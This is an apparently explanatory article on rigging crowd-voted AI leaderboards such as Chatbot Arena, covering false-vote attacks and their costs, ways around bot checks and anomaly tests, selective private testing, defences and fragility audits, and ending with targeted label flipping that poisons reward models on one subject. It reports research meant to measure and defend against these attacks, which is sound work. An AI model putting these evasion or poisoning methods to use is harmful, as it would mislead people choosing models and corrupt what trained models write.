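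| Target model | Real votes on record | Change in rank | False votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |

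In the last row the attacker votes against the target, to push a leader down.

The attacker needs about 65 interactions for every vote because the site chooses the models. Each battle uses two of the 129 models, so a given model appears in about one battle in 65. To be shown Gemini 1.5 Pro about 700 times, the attacker has to start 45,000 battles and abandon more than 44,000.

So few votes are enough because the leading models' scores are so close together. As a rough calculation, suppose a model has N votes on record against equally strong opponents and has won half. If an attacker adds m false wins and the opponents' scores don't change, the model's Bradley–Terry score rises by about 2m/(N + m). For Gemini 1.5 Pro, 696 false wins add 0.067, or about 12 points on the Elo scale. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3,127 add about 21 points. The score of a model with few votes is easier to change because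 each false vote is a larger share of its record.

The live leaderboard has since grown to about 300 models, with more than 5 million votes on the main text ranking, according to Fleisig and colleagues. If the site showed all 300 equally often, an attacker would see the target model only once in 150 battles on average.

But Arena shows new models more often, which makes them easier targets. On 13 October 2024, Zhao and colleagues had a program send 100 prompts to the live site. Two versions of Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model family released two days later, each wrote about a tenth of the answers. Since each battle has two answers, each version appeared in roughly a fifth of the battles. At that rate, casting 696 false votes would take about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000. A new model also has few votes, so its rank is easiest to change when its developer is announcing it.

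Zhao and colleagues also simulated adversarial voting, using the same 55,000 Arena votes as in their study of random voting. When attackers cast 10% of the votes, always for the target model, all three models tested rose: Llama-2-7b-chat from 21st to 17th, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 from 36th to 29th, and Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th. The same share of random votes had moved one model up and one down, and left the third in place. At 1%, the effect was small enough for chance to mask it, and Llama-2-7b-chat fell two places despite the votes in its favour. An attacker would need many votes to reach 10% for an established model, but only 200 of a new model's first 2,000.

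### Helping a model by voting on others

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes in the other battles can also help the attacker, because every vote can shift every model's score.

Suppose the target T ranks just below a rival R, and the site pairs R with a third model X. A vote for X lowers R's score and raises X's. T's score usually moves a little too, because it depends partly on T's own battles with R and X. T can overtake R without gaining points, as long as R's score falls further than T's.

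Using 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, Min and colleagues compared this strategy with voting only on the target's battles. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can raise a model's rank. On average, 5,000 rigged votes raised the test models by five places, while voting only when the target appeared raised them by one place over the same number of battles. With 50,000, the gains were about 22 and 13 places. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so their totals correspond to Huang and colleagues' interactions, and the strategy reduces the number of battles needed by more than it first appears. Their test models started around 92nd place on average, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred votes would put a model first.

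How well the attack works depends on what the attacker knows, and Min and colleagues varied four conditions:

- **Past votes.** The attacker may have the full voting record or only the published scores.
- **Model names.** The attacker may know who wrote each answer or have to guess.
- **Choice of models.** The attacker may or may not know how often the site shows each model.
- **Other voters.** Honest votes may arrive during the attack and change the scores.

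On the real Arena, an attacker has the published scores, must guess the models' names, doesn't know exactly how the site picks models, and competes with honest voters. None of these conditions stopped the attack in simulation. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the target model rose four to six places instead of about ten. It still rose five or six places when the site never showed it. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by at most a place or two.

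Min and colleagues also tested all four obstacles together on a smaller copy of the leaderboard, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The attacker gained three to five places on average, depending on the method, compared with about two for an attacker who voted only on the target model and always recognised it. The classifier they trained picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. It did better on real answers from Arena, identifying at least 22 of every 30 from each of three models, and often all 30.

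### Why Bradley–Terry scores behave like a Borda count

Votes on other models matter because Bradley–Terry scores share a property with the Borda count, an old election rule. Under this rule, each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. A candidate's total is therefore the number of one-to-one comparisons it wins across all voters.

When every pair of models meets equally often, ranking models by Bradley–Terry score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. At the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins. Real leaderboards don't match every pair equally often, so the two rankings agree only approximately.

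Suppose five raters judge models A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five raters prefer A to B, yet B wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. B gets more points because everyone prefers it to C, while two raters put A below C.

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same preferences, with equal numbers of votes on each pair, puts B about 53 Elo points ahead of A. The fitted scores imply that B would win 58% of its battles with A, but it wins only 40%. If C were removed from the leaderboard, A would rank first.

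There are several ways for A's supporters to reverse the result:

| Situation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only, honest votes | **3** | 2 | | |
| C included, honest votes | 6 | **7** | 2 | |
| Two of A's supporters falsely put C above B | **6** | 5 | 4 | |
| Two more honest raters who rank them A, B, C | **10** | 9 | 2 | |
| A fourth model, D, joins and all votes are honest | **11** | 9 | 4 | 6 |

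In the third row, the only change is that A's supporters vote for C when the site pairs it with B. In the fourth, every vote is sincere, but more of the votes come from people who favour A or are cast on prompts that favour it. In the last row, A's three supporters place D between A and B, while the other two raters place it last. D is not a contender for first place, but it beats B more often than it beats A, which is enough to change the winner.

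### Strategic voting, prompting and nomination

Fleisig and colleagues tested these methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For the attacks that used extra votes or prompts, they allowed up to 10,000, a tenth of the total.

Strategic voting raised some models by up to 20 places. This version recalculated the scores before every vote to find the choice that would help the target model most. A simpler rule that needed much less computation gained up to 15 places by voting for the target when it appeared and for the weaker of the two models when it didn't. The simpler rule worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the recalculating method. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

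An attacker using **strategic prompting** asks questions on which the target model does well and votes honestly for the better answer. Fleisig and colleagues chose prompts by language, because a model's rank can vary a lot between languages. Extra battles in Hungarian took Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and extra battles in Croatian took Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 extra battles could change a ranking. Choosing prompts by other traits, such as whether they involved maths or creativity, raised a model by up to 14 places. Someone who speaks Croatian and likes Llama would cast much the same votes, so intent is hard to judge from the data.

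**Strategic nomination** means adding models to the leaderboard, like D in the example. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped the target most, and assumed the copies would get the same results as the original. One model jumped from 19th to 4th, but the average gain was under three places. Anyone trying this on a real site would have to persuade the operator to accept ten near-identical models.

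In the study, combining nomination with prompting, without strategic voting, moved one model up 45 places. That gain was atypical, since only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places from the combination.

Something like the nomination effect also happens without an attacker. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time from the data, which shifted some of the remaining models by up to four places relative to one another. Part of this shift came from having fewer votes, because removing the same number of random battles also moved models. But removing some families shifted models more than random removal could.

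All of these experiments used old data, because the researchers considered it unethical to try the attacks on the live site. For their main results on strategic voting, they also assumed that the attacker could identify the models. In their tests, the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard. If that holds, an attack that takes 2,000 votes on a ranking with 100,000 votes would take 100,000 on Arena's text ranking, which has 5 million. The tests only went up to twice the original data, so this is a long extrapolation. The more immediate risk is to smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, which have about as many votes as the test data.

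### Picking the best of many private versions

A developer can improve its position more safely by using Arena's private tests of unreleased models. If it tests many versions and publishes only the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, even if every vote is honest.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled battles on the site between January and March 2025 to find out which developers were testing private models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and so has a stake in the argument.

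Luck alone can produce a sizeable advantage. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each measured score varies around the true value with the same standard error. Each score has a 97.7% chance of being less than two standard errors too high, so the chance that this holds for all 27 is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%. In nearly half of such trials, at least one version therefore scores more than two standard errors above its true value. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is almost exactly two standard errors too high.

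With 2,000 votes per version against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 8 Elo points, so the winner's initial rating would be about 16 points too high. New votes don't have this bias, so if the site kept the original votes and collected 2,000 more after release, the excess would fall to about 8 points and keep shrinking as more votes came in. Discarding the test votes would remove the excess immediately.

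In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, and the part due to luck is smaller than in this calculation.

### Arena's reply

Arena answered the paper point by point:

| Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|
| A few large firms had privileged access to private testing. | Any developer may test several versions, within the site's capacity. Arena had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. |
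| The policy was unstated. | Arena had published it in March 2024. |
| In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. | The researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades. |
| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069. | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise. |
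| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data. | Open models received 40.9%, counting those that release their weights but not everything else. |
| Adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. | Arena-Hard has 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it says nothing certain about human votes. |

Arena has good reason to dispute the 100-point figure. Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about it, since they also give a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. The calculation above gives about 14 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's 11.

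Arena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error. This is compatible with the criticism, because a developer exploits that noise by publishing only the higher score. Four other models ranked between the two copies. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between.

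The argument over open models is mostly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues also report that models with open weights received 29.7% of the data. Adding the 8.9% for fully open-source models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

A testing policy that is open to everyone can still favour developers who know about it and have many versions to test. Arena conceded part of this by promising to state explicitly that all developers may test several versions. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. By the calculation above, a little of the excess would remain after those votes if the site kept the test votes. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the finding that one provider had tested 27 private versions.

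### The Llama 4 version tuned for the site

Arena also argued that private testing is good because it helps developers find models that people prefer. The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed the weakness in that argument, because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta placed on the leaderboard was not the one it released to the public.

The Decoder reports that after users criticised Meta, the company acknowledged that it had optimised this version for the benchmark. The ordinary Maverick did significantly worse when Meta submitted it. According to Surge AI, the tuned version responded to "what time is it?" with bold text, emojis and several bullet points, but avoided answering the question.

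More votes would not have corrected this, because voters did prefer the tuned version. The score was accurate for a model that the public couldn't use. Someone choosing a model from a leaderboard should therefore check that its name and version match what the developer sells.

Even when the versions match, a developer can train a model towards the tastes of Arena's visitors. The experiment with Arena data provides some evidence of this. The extra data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, whose prompts resemble Arena's, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. As Arena points out, the experiment didn't measure human votes, so the size of any gain on the real leaderboard is unknown.

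### Submitting the same model several times

A developer can benefit from luck even without private testing. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer openly submits several copies of one model and all of them stay on the leaderboard, in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. Each copy gets its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score. The developer advertises whichever copy ranks highest, and few people notice the others.

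If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead, there are 14 entries, and that developer's chance rises to 5/14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues tested the effect of extra copies of a model on a snapshot of Arena from 1 January 2026. They treated the published scores as the models' true strengths and simulated honest votes from them, so copies of the same model could differ in score only by chance. One extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories such as coding, where each pair of models had about 30 votes or fewer.

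The leading models are so close in score that a small change can move a model many places. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 Elo points, or about 3 points per place on average. A developer could also submit two saved versions from the same training run, which would work nearly as well as exact copies and make deliberate cloning hard to tell from ordinary product updates.

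### Is there evidence of real vote fraud?

In January 2025, Arena said in Huang and colleagues' paper that it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard with false votes. No confirmed case appears to have become public since. The closest example is a live test by Zhao and colleagues, whose program got past the site's bot checks and submitted votes, all of them ties to avoid helping any model.

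The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that fraud is rare. A careful attacker would vote much as other people do, so false votes could be hard to spot even in Arena's published voting data. The published attacks show that fraud was feasible in simulation, but how often anyone has tried it on the real site is unknown.

Developers have a motive to game leaderboards, and so can traders who bet on AI rankings in prediction markets. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes a contract on the exchange Kalshi that pays out according to which company leads LiveBench's coding table on 31 December 2026. LiveBench is scored automatically, so false votes can't affect it, but a similar contract on a public vote would give traders a reason to cast false votes.

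Something like this may already have happened in music. In June 2026 the song "Earrings" by Malcolm Todd briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart, according to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. Kalshi had a market at the time on whether Todd would have a number one that month, and traders had put the chance at about 2.5%. Spotify later removed more than 500,000 artificial streams. The timing doesn't prove that a trader bought the streams, and Castle has an interest in making the threat sound serious because it sells security services.

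A developer wants a high rank to last for months, so it loses if the site finds and removes the false votes a week later. But a trader betting on the leaderboard needs those votes to survive only until the market settles.

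## Protecting a public vote and checking how fragile its ranking is

An attacker with enough money can hire people to cast false votes by hand, so no defence makes a public vote completely safe. The operator can still make attacks expensive and check how few votes would have to change to alter the ranking. This check is useful even if every vote is honest.

### What an attack costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

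cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of learning to identify the models

N is the number of actions, such as votes or interactions, and m is the most actions the site allows one account. The brackets round N/m up to a whole number of accounts.

The last term is a one-off cost. Training a classifier for one prompt takes 50 answers from each of 30 models. At 512 tokens per answer, each model generates 25,600 tokens, which cost about $0.128 for a proprietary model and $0.046 for an open one at the prices in the study. Using ten proprietary and twenty open models costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the study's 200 prompts.

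On a site without defences, an attacker could use a single account for every interaction, and each interaction would cost almost nothing. In simulation, moving Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first took 45,000 interactions, which would cost about $440 in total.

Now suppose the site allows 20 actions per account and an account costs $1. The attacker needs 2,250 accounts, which cost $2,250. If the site also rejects repeated prompts, each of the 45,000 interactions needs a new prompt and a new classifier, and these cost $99,000 in all.

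| Defences | Accounts | Identifying the models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost free | $440 | $440 |
| 20 actions per account | $2,250 | $440 | $2,690 |
| 20 actions per account, no repeated prompts | $2,250 | $99,000 | $101,250 |

The last total depends on what the site counts as a repeat. If it checks only prompts that led to a vote, the attacker can send the same prompt until the target appears, vote, and then switch to a new one. The attack needs 696 votes, so it would take only 696 different prompts, which would cost about $1,530. To get the full benefit, the site has to count prompts from abandoned battles too.

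For a new model, which the site shows more often, the attack might take only 3,500 interactions, so the prompts would cost $7,700. A developer promoting its own model may not need classifiers. It could log every answer the model gives through its API and check whether an answer on the site is in the log.

### What the defences cost honest users

**Login** makes extra accounts harder to get, because each one needs an email address, a phone number or a social media profile. Most honest users already have these, but some may ask different questions or leave if the site can link their votes to them.

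**Rate limits** force the attacker to use more accounts. In the study's voting data, 477,322 users cast about 1.67 million votes, an average of 3.5 each, so a limit of 20 votes per person would probably affect few users. The study suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' activity, such as the median. A limit at the median seems too strict because it could restrict up to half of all users, including the most active. A daily limit is less strict but mainly slows the attack. At 20 interactions a day, 75 accounts could complete all 45,000 in 30 days.

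**Human-verification tests** (CAPTCHAs) require visitors to prove that they aren't programs. Attackers can pay services to solve them automatically. Assuming a fifth of a cent per solution, 45,000 would cost $90. A test in every battle would therefore annoy honest visitors without deterring a serious attacker.

**Rejecting repeated prompts** also throws out honest votes, because many people type the same greetings and riddles. The site also needs to catch close rewordings, since an attacker's classifier trained on one prompt may still work on a slightly different version.

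**Discarding votes when a model names itself** blocks the easiest way to identify it. Asking "Who are you?" worked more than 90% of the time for every model in the study, though it usually revealed only the model family, not the version. An attacker can get around a simple filter by asking for the name in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The filter may also discard honest votes on questions about ChatGPT or Claude.

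Fleisig and colleagues also recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. The simulated attacker abandoned over 98% of its comparisons. But honest visitors often leave without voting too, and forcing them to choose would produce more apathetic votes. It would be better to treat a very high abandonment rate as a reason to examine an account.

By January 2025, Arena had bot detection, vote limits, a system for detecting malicious users and a filter for model names, and it removed some repeated prompts. It was also adding login and Google's reCAPTCHA test.

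Arena's evaluation policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, also restricts developers (Arena, 2026). A developer who wants a public score before release must keep the model on the site for at least 30 days and publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score's appearance. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena treats the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, so the developer gains less from a lucky private test.

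### Spotting suspicious voters

An operator can check how unlikely a voting record would be for an ordinary user. The test in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* starts with past votes, which show how often users prefer each model to each other model. The site multiplies the probabilities of a voter's choices to get the likelihood L of the whole record, then calculates

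T = −2 ln L

A larger T means the voter's record is less likely. The site simulates many ordinary voters in the same battles and flags the real voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters have a T at least as large.

Suppose a voter judges 40 battles in which users normally choose the stronger model 75% of the time. An ordinary voter would choose it about 30 times, while an attacker who clicks at random whenever the target model is absent would choose it about 20 times. Only about one ordinary voter in 1,700 would choose it 20 times or fewer, so the test would flag the attacker.

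The test has little power on short voting records. An ordinary voter would pick the weaker model in three out of three such battles with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%, which is still above the 1% threshold. An attacker could therefore pass the test by spreading the votes over many accounts that cast three each. Using more accounts lowers m in the cost formula, which makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it. Close battles are also uninformative, because ordinary users are about as likely to vote for one model as the other.

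A 1% threshold would flag roughly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the study's data even if all of them were honest and had the same tastes. People with unusual tastes are more likely to be flagged. If the site deleted their votes automatically, the ranking would move towards the majority's preferences, so the site should look more closely at flagged accounts instead.

An attacker can also avoid the test by copying the public ranking. The attacker uses the published scores and the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how often ordinary users prefer one model to another, then votes at those rates when the target is absent. When the target appears, the attacker votes for it. With 129 models, 40 battles include the target less than once on average, so the attacker's voting record looks almost entirely ordinary. In the study's experiments, attackers who did this easily escaped detection.

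Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, because honest votes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They acknowledge that manipulation is hard to detect this way when attackers split the work among a group or falsify only some of their votes.

### Publishing slightly altered scores

To catch attackers who copy the ranking, the site can add random noise to the scores it publishes and keep the accurate ones private. The attackers then imitate preferences that ordinary users don't have. For each voter, the site calculates

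P(votes if the voter follows the altered scores)/P(votes if the voter is ordinary)

and investigates voters with a high ratio. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more copiers for the same rate of false alarms, provided that both probabilities are correct.

Suppose ordinary users prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, but the altered scores imply that they prefer Y 60% of the time. A vote for Y is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from a copier as from an ordinary user, and a vote for X is 1.5 times as likely from an ordinary user. In 40 such battles, a copier would typically choose Y 24 times and X 16 times. That set of votes is 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as likely from a copier as from an ordinary user.

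This alteration would turn a 70-point lead on the Elo scale into a 70-point deficit, which would badly mislead readers. Turning a 14-point lead into a 14-point deficit would do less harm, but the site would then need about 1,000 votes from the copier to reach the same ratio. In the study's simulations too, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their correct ranks.

Even small alterations would reorder the top of Arena's leaderboard, where the scores are very close. The study also proposes showing each user different altered scores. If the noise is independent across users, an attacker with many accounts could average the scores to approximate the real ones. Publishing deliberately inaccurate scores would also be hard to reconcile with Arena's invitation to audit its leaderboard.

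### Changing how much each vote counts

Checks on voters can't stop strategic prompting, because the votes may be sincere. Suppose a model wins 45% of 98,000 battles in English and 70% of 2,000 in Hungarian, which is 45.5% overall. If someone adds 10,000 Hungarian battles and the model wins 70% of those too, its overall share rises to 47.7%, although the model hasn't improved.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. The model's share would then be 57.5% with or without the extra battles. But false votes in a small group would have more effect. In this example, 200 false wins in Hungarian would raise the equally weighted share by 1.4 percentage points, about 12 times as much as they would raise the ordinary share. The site could avoid this by weighting each language by its normal proportion of traffic, here 98% and 2%,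 and keeping those weights fixed.

An attacker can also choose prompts by a trait that the site hasn't used for grouping. Fleisig and colleagues outline a scoring formula that instead measures how similar each prompt and answer is to the others, so that each additional similar battle has less effect. They propose it only in theory, and calculating the similarities could take a lot of computation.

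One tested defence against strategic nomination uses a harmonic version of the Borda count, also called the Dowdall rule. A voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Wins over weak candidates therefore matter less.

In the earlier example with five raters, three ranked the models A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. Under the harmonic count, A beats B by 3.67 points to 3.5. Adding model D, which made A the winner under the ordinary Borda count, widens A's lead to 3.67 against 3 but doesn't change the winner.

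Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses a harmonic version. Research that Fleisig and colleagues cite found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, but these strategies seemed much less effective in Nauru.

To adapt the rule for a leaderboard, Fleisig and colleagues ranked models by how many others they beat head to head. They then gave wins by the model at rank r a weight of

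(1 − β) + β/r

before fitting the Bradley–Terry scores. Setting β to 0 leaves the votes unchanged, and setting it to 1 applies the harmonic weights in full. At β = 0.75, a win by the top model counts as 1 and a win by the tenth model as 0.325.

| β | Largest gain from added models | Average best gain | Pairs of models that change order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | None |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.4% |
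| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 2.7% |
| 1.00 | 12 | 4.39 | 7.4% |

The last column compares each reweighted ranking with the ordinary one before any attack. Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A β of 0.5 also looks reasonable, since it lowers both the largest and average gains and changes the original ranking less. The weights were tested only against strategic nomination, so their effect on other attacks is unknown. A simpler precaution is to stop developers from submitting many similar models at once.

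### Finding the votes that decide first place

A ranking can depend on a few votes even when nobody is cheating. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched public voting data for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. (This Huang is not the one who led the study of attack costs.)

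In both votes, one of those GPT-4 versions had lost to a much weaker model. One prompt was about making Python code installable as a package, and the other was about C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. The voters may have been careless or wanted something simpler.

Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, since there are about 1.65 billion pairs alone. Huang and colleagues instead calculate an influence score for each vote, which estimates how much removing it would change the gap between two models. If the other models' scores stay fixed, removing a vote changes a model's score by about

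(p − y)/I

Here p is the model's predicted chance of winning the battle, y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all its battles. Removing an unexpected result changes the score most. If the model had a 90% chance of winning, removing a loss raises its score by 0.9/I, while removing a win lowers it by 0.1/I.

For a model with 5,000 battles and an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, I is 1,000. Removing two unexpected losses of this kind would raise the model's score by 0.0018, or about 0.3 Elo points. If removing so few votes can change the leader, the top two models are practically tied.

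The audit adds up the estimated effects of removing the most influential votes until the total predicts a change of leader, then removes those votes and refits the scores to check the prediction. This took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. A confirmed change proves that the ranking is fragile, but the audit can miss fragile rankings because some votes have a large effect only when removed together.

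### Why the counts differ

Oyarhoseini and colleagues audited the same Arena votes and needed to drop five to change the leader. When they instead flipped votes, reversing the winner of each, they needed three.

Flipping a vote has a larger effect than dropping it because flipping replaces evidence for one model with evidence for the other. Flipping changes a model's score by about 1/I, compared with 0.5/I for dropping a vote between evenly matched models. The difference is smaller for an unexpected result, because dropping that vote already changes the score by close to 1/I.

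| Votes | Drops, Huang et al. | Drops, Oyarhoseini et al. | Flips, Oyarhoseini et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human raters | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The two counts of dropped votes probably differ because the teams approximated influence differently. Both teams counted a tie as one win for each side, so the treatment of ties doesn't explain the difference. Both searches can also miss the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the ranking. If the fitted rankings were the same, the smaller confirmed count is closer to the true minimum, and the figure of 179 for WebDev Arena makes its ranking look much more stable than it is.

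MT-Bench's ranking was much less fragile than the Arena rankings. Changing its leader from GPT-4 to Claude-v1 took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because 58 expert-level raters judged answers to 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones. But when an AI judge replaced those raters, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes, a larger share than in any of the Arena datasets, so the raters' expertise can't be the whole explanation. MT-Bench also compared only six models, so the leader had fewer close rivals.

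Chatbot Arena's top ranking is fragile partly because the leading models are close rivals. When Huang and colleagues excluded every battle involving the second-placed model, they had to drop 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. Excluding the models in second to fifth place raised the number to 63, still only about 0.1% of the votes. This kind of fragility isn't specific to AI. In the basketball data, dropping 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

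An audit can also show how much a ranking depends on including one particular model. Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its battles, 6.2% of the total, from the Chatbot Arena data. This changed the rank of 28 of the remaining models, some by as many as ten places. An operator should run this check before retiring a model.

### Why a worst case is not a likely error

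The audit found two decisive votes among 57,477 by deliberately searching for the most damaging ones. Ordinary sampling error affects votes at random, so the finding doesn't mean the ranking is likely to be wrong. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. On the other datasets, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

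A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if the site collected another sample of votes in the same way, whereas an audit shows whether a few votes already in the data determine the result. Neither reveals a bias that most voters share, such as a preference for long answers.

The worst case still matters when deciding which votes to exclude, because with a lead this small, deleting two suspicious votes could decide which developer gets to advertise first place. This is another reason to set the exclusion rules in advance. Outsiders can only add votes, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed nine well-chosen extra votes to change the leader. A real attacker would need more than nine battles to cast those votes.

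### How to report the ranking

A leaderboard can give models the same rank when the votes don't clearly separate them. Under the rule Huang and colleagues describe for LMArena, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own:

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,490 to 1,510 | 1 |
| B | 1,495 | 1,487 to 1,503 | 1 |
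| C | 1,480 | 1,468 to 1,492 | 1 |
| D | 1,470 | 1,464 to 1,476 | 3 |

D ranks third because only A's and B's intervals lie entirely above its own. Shared ranks are harder to change, but a rank can still change as soon as two intervals start or stop overlapping. In the Chatbot Arena data, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes instead of two to change which models shared first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one without their intervals overlapping. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of the scores.

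Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the scores have independent errors and the same standard error s, the intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92s apart, but the difference is significant at the 5% level from 2.77s. The operator should therefore also publish a confidence interval for the difference in score between any two models that readers are likely to compare.

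A report that includes audit results for two nearly tied models might read: "A and B share first place. A leads by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −9 to 9. Removing two of 57,477 votes reverses their order, and removing a random 1% changes the leader in 23% of trials." The interval is invented, but the audit results are those for Chatbot Arena. The operator should also state how many people voted, which votes it excluded and which audit method it used, since different methods can give very different counts of the votes whose removal would reverse the order.

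The votes behind a fragile ranking can still be valid. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest reporting such a ranking more cautiously, delaying an update or collecting more comparisons where they would help most. In their test on the Chatbot Arena data, adding 25 comparisons chosen this way reduced a measure of the ranking's overall uncertainty by about 1%, while adding random ones slightly increased it.

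## When corrupted preferences are used to train a model

A false label in preference data can change what a model writes for everyone who uses it. Deleting the label after training doesn't alter the model, so the developer has to retrain it or return to an earlier version. A false vote on a leaderboard misleads people who read the ranking, but the operator can repair the ranking by deleting the vote. One vote can do both kinds of damage, because Arena passes some of its visitors' feedback to developers.

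False labels are dangerous when many of them are wrong in the same direction, either because an attacker planned it or because honest raters share a bias. A single false label among 100,000 will rarely matter.

### One flipped label in a reward model

Label flipping means reversing a recorded preference, so that the data mark the worse answer as the better one. To see what this does, start with the penalty, or loss, that a reward model receives for each pair of answers:

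loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

This is the penalty −log p from the leaderboard fit, with the reward model's scores r in place of the models' strengths. Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Suppose the reward model scores a good answer 2 points above a bad one. Since σ(2) is 0.88, a correct label has a loss of 0.13. Training on it widens the gap, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If someone flips the label, the loss rises to 2.13, and training narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.88. The false label's gradient is about seven times as large as the correct one's, because the gradient is larger when the model's scores disagree with the label.

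Correct labels on similar pairs counteract the false ones. If honest raters would always choose the good answer and someone flips a share f of the labels, the two effects balance when σ(gap) = 1 − f. The gap is about 2.2 with 10% of labels flipped and 0.4 with 40% flipped. The bad answer gets the higher reward only if more than half the labels are false. Random flips therefore weaken a reward model's preferences but seldom reverse them.

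An attacker who targets one subject needs to flip far fewer preferences. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pairs concern a particular product. Flipping 600 of them, or 0.6% of the dataset, marks the worse answer as preferred in most pairs on that subject. If the reward model can distinguish that subject from others, it will learn to score the worse answers higher on it and behave normally on the rest.

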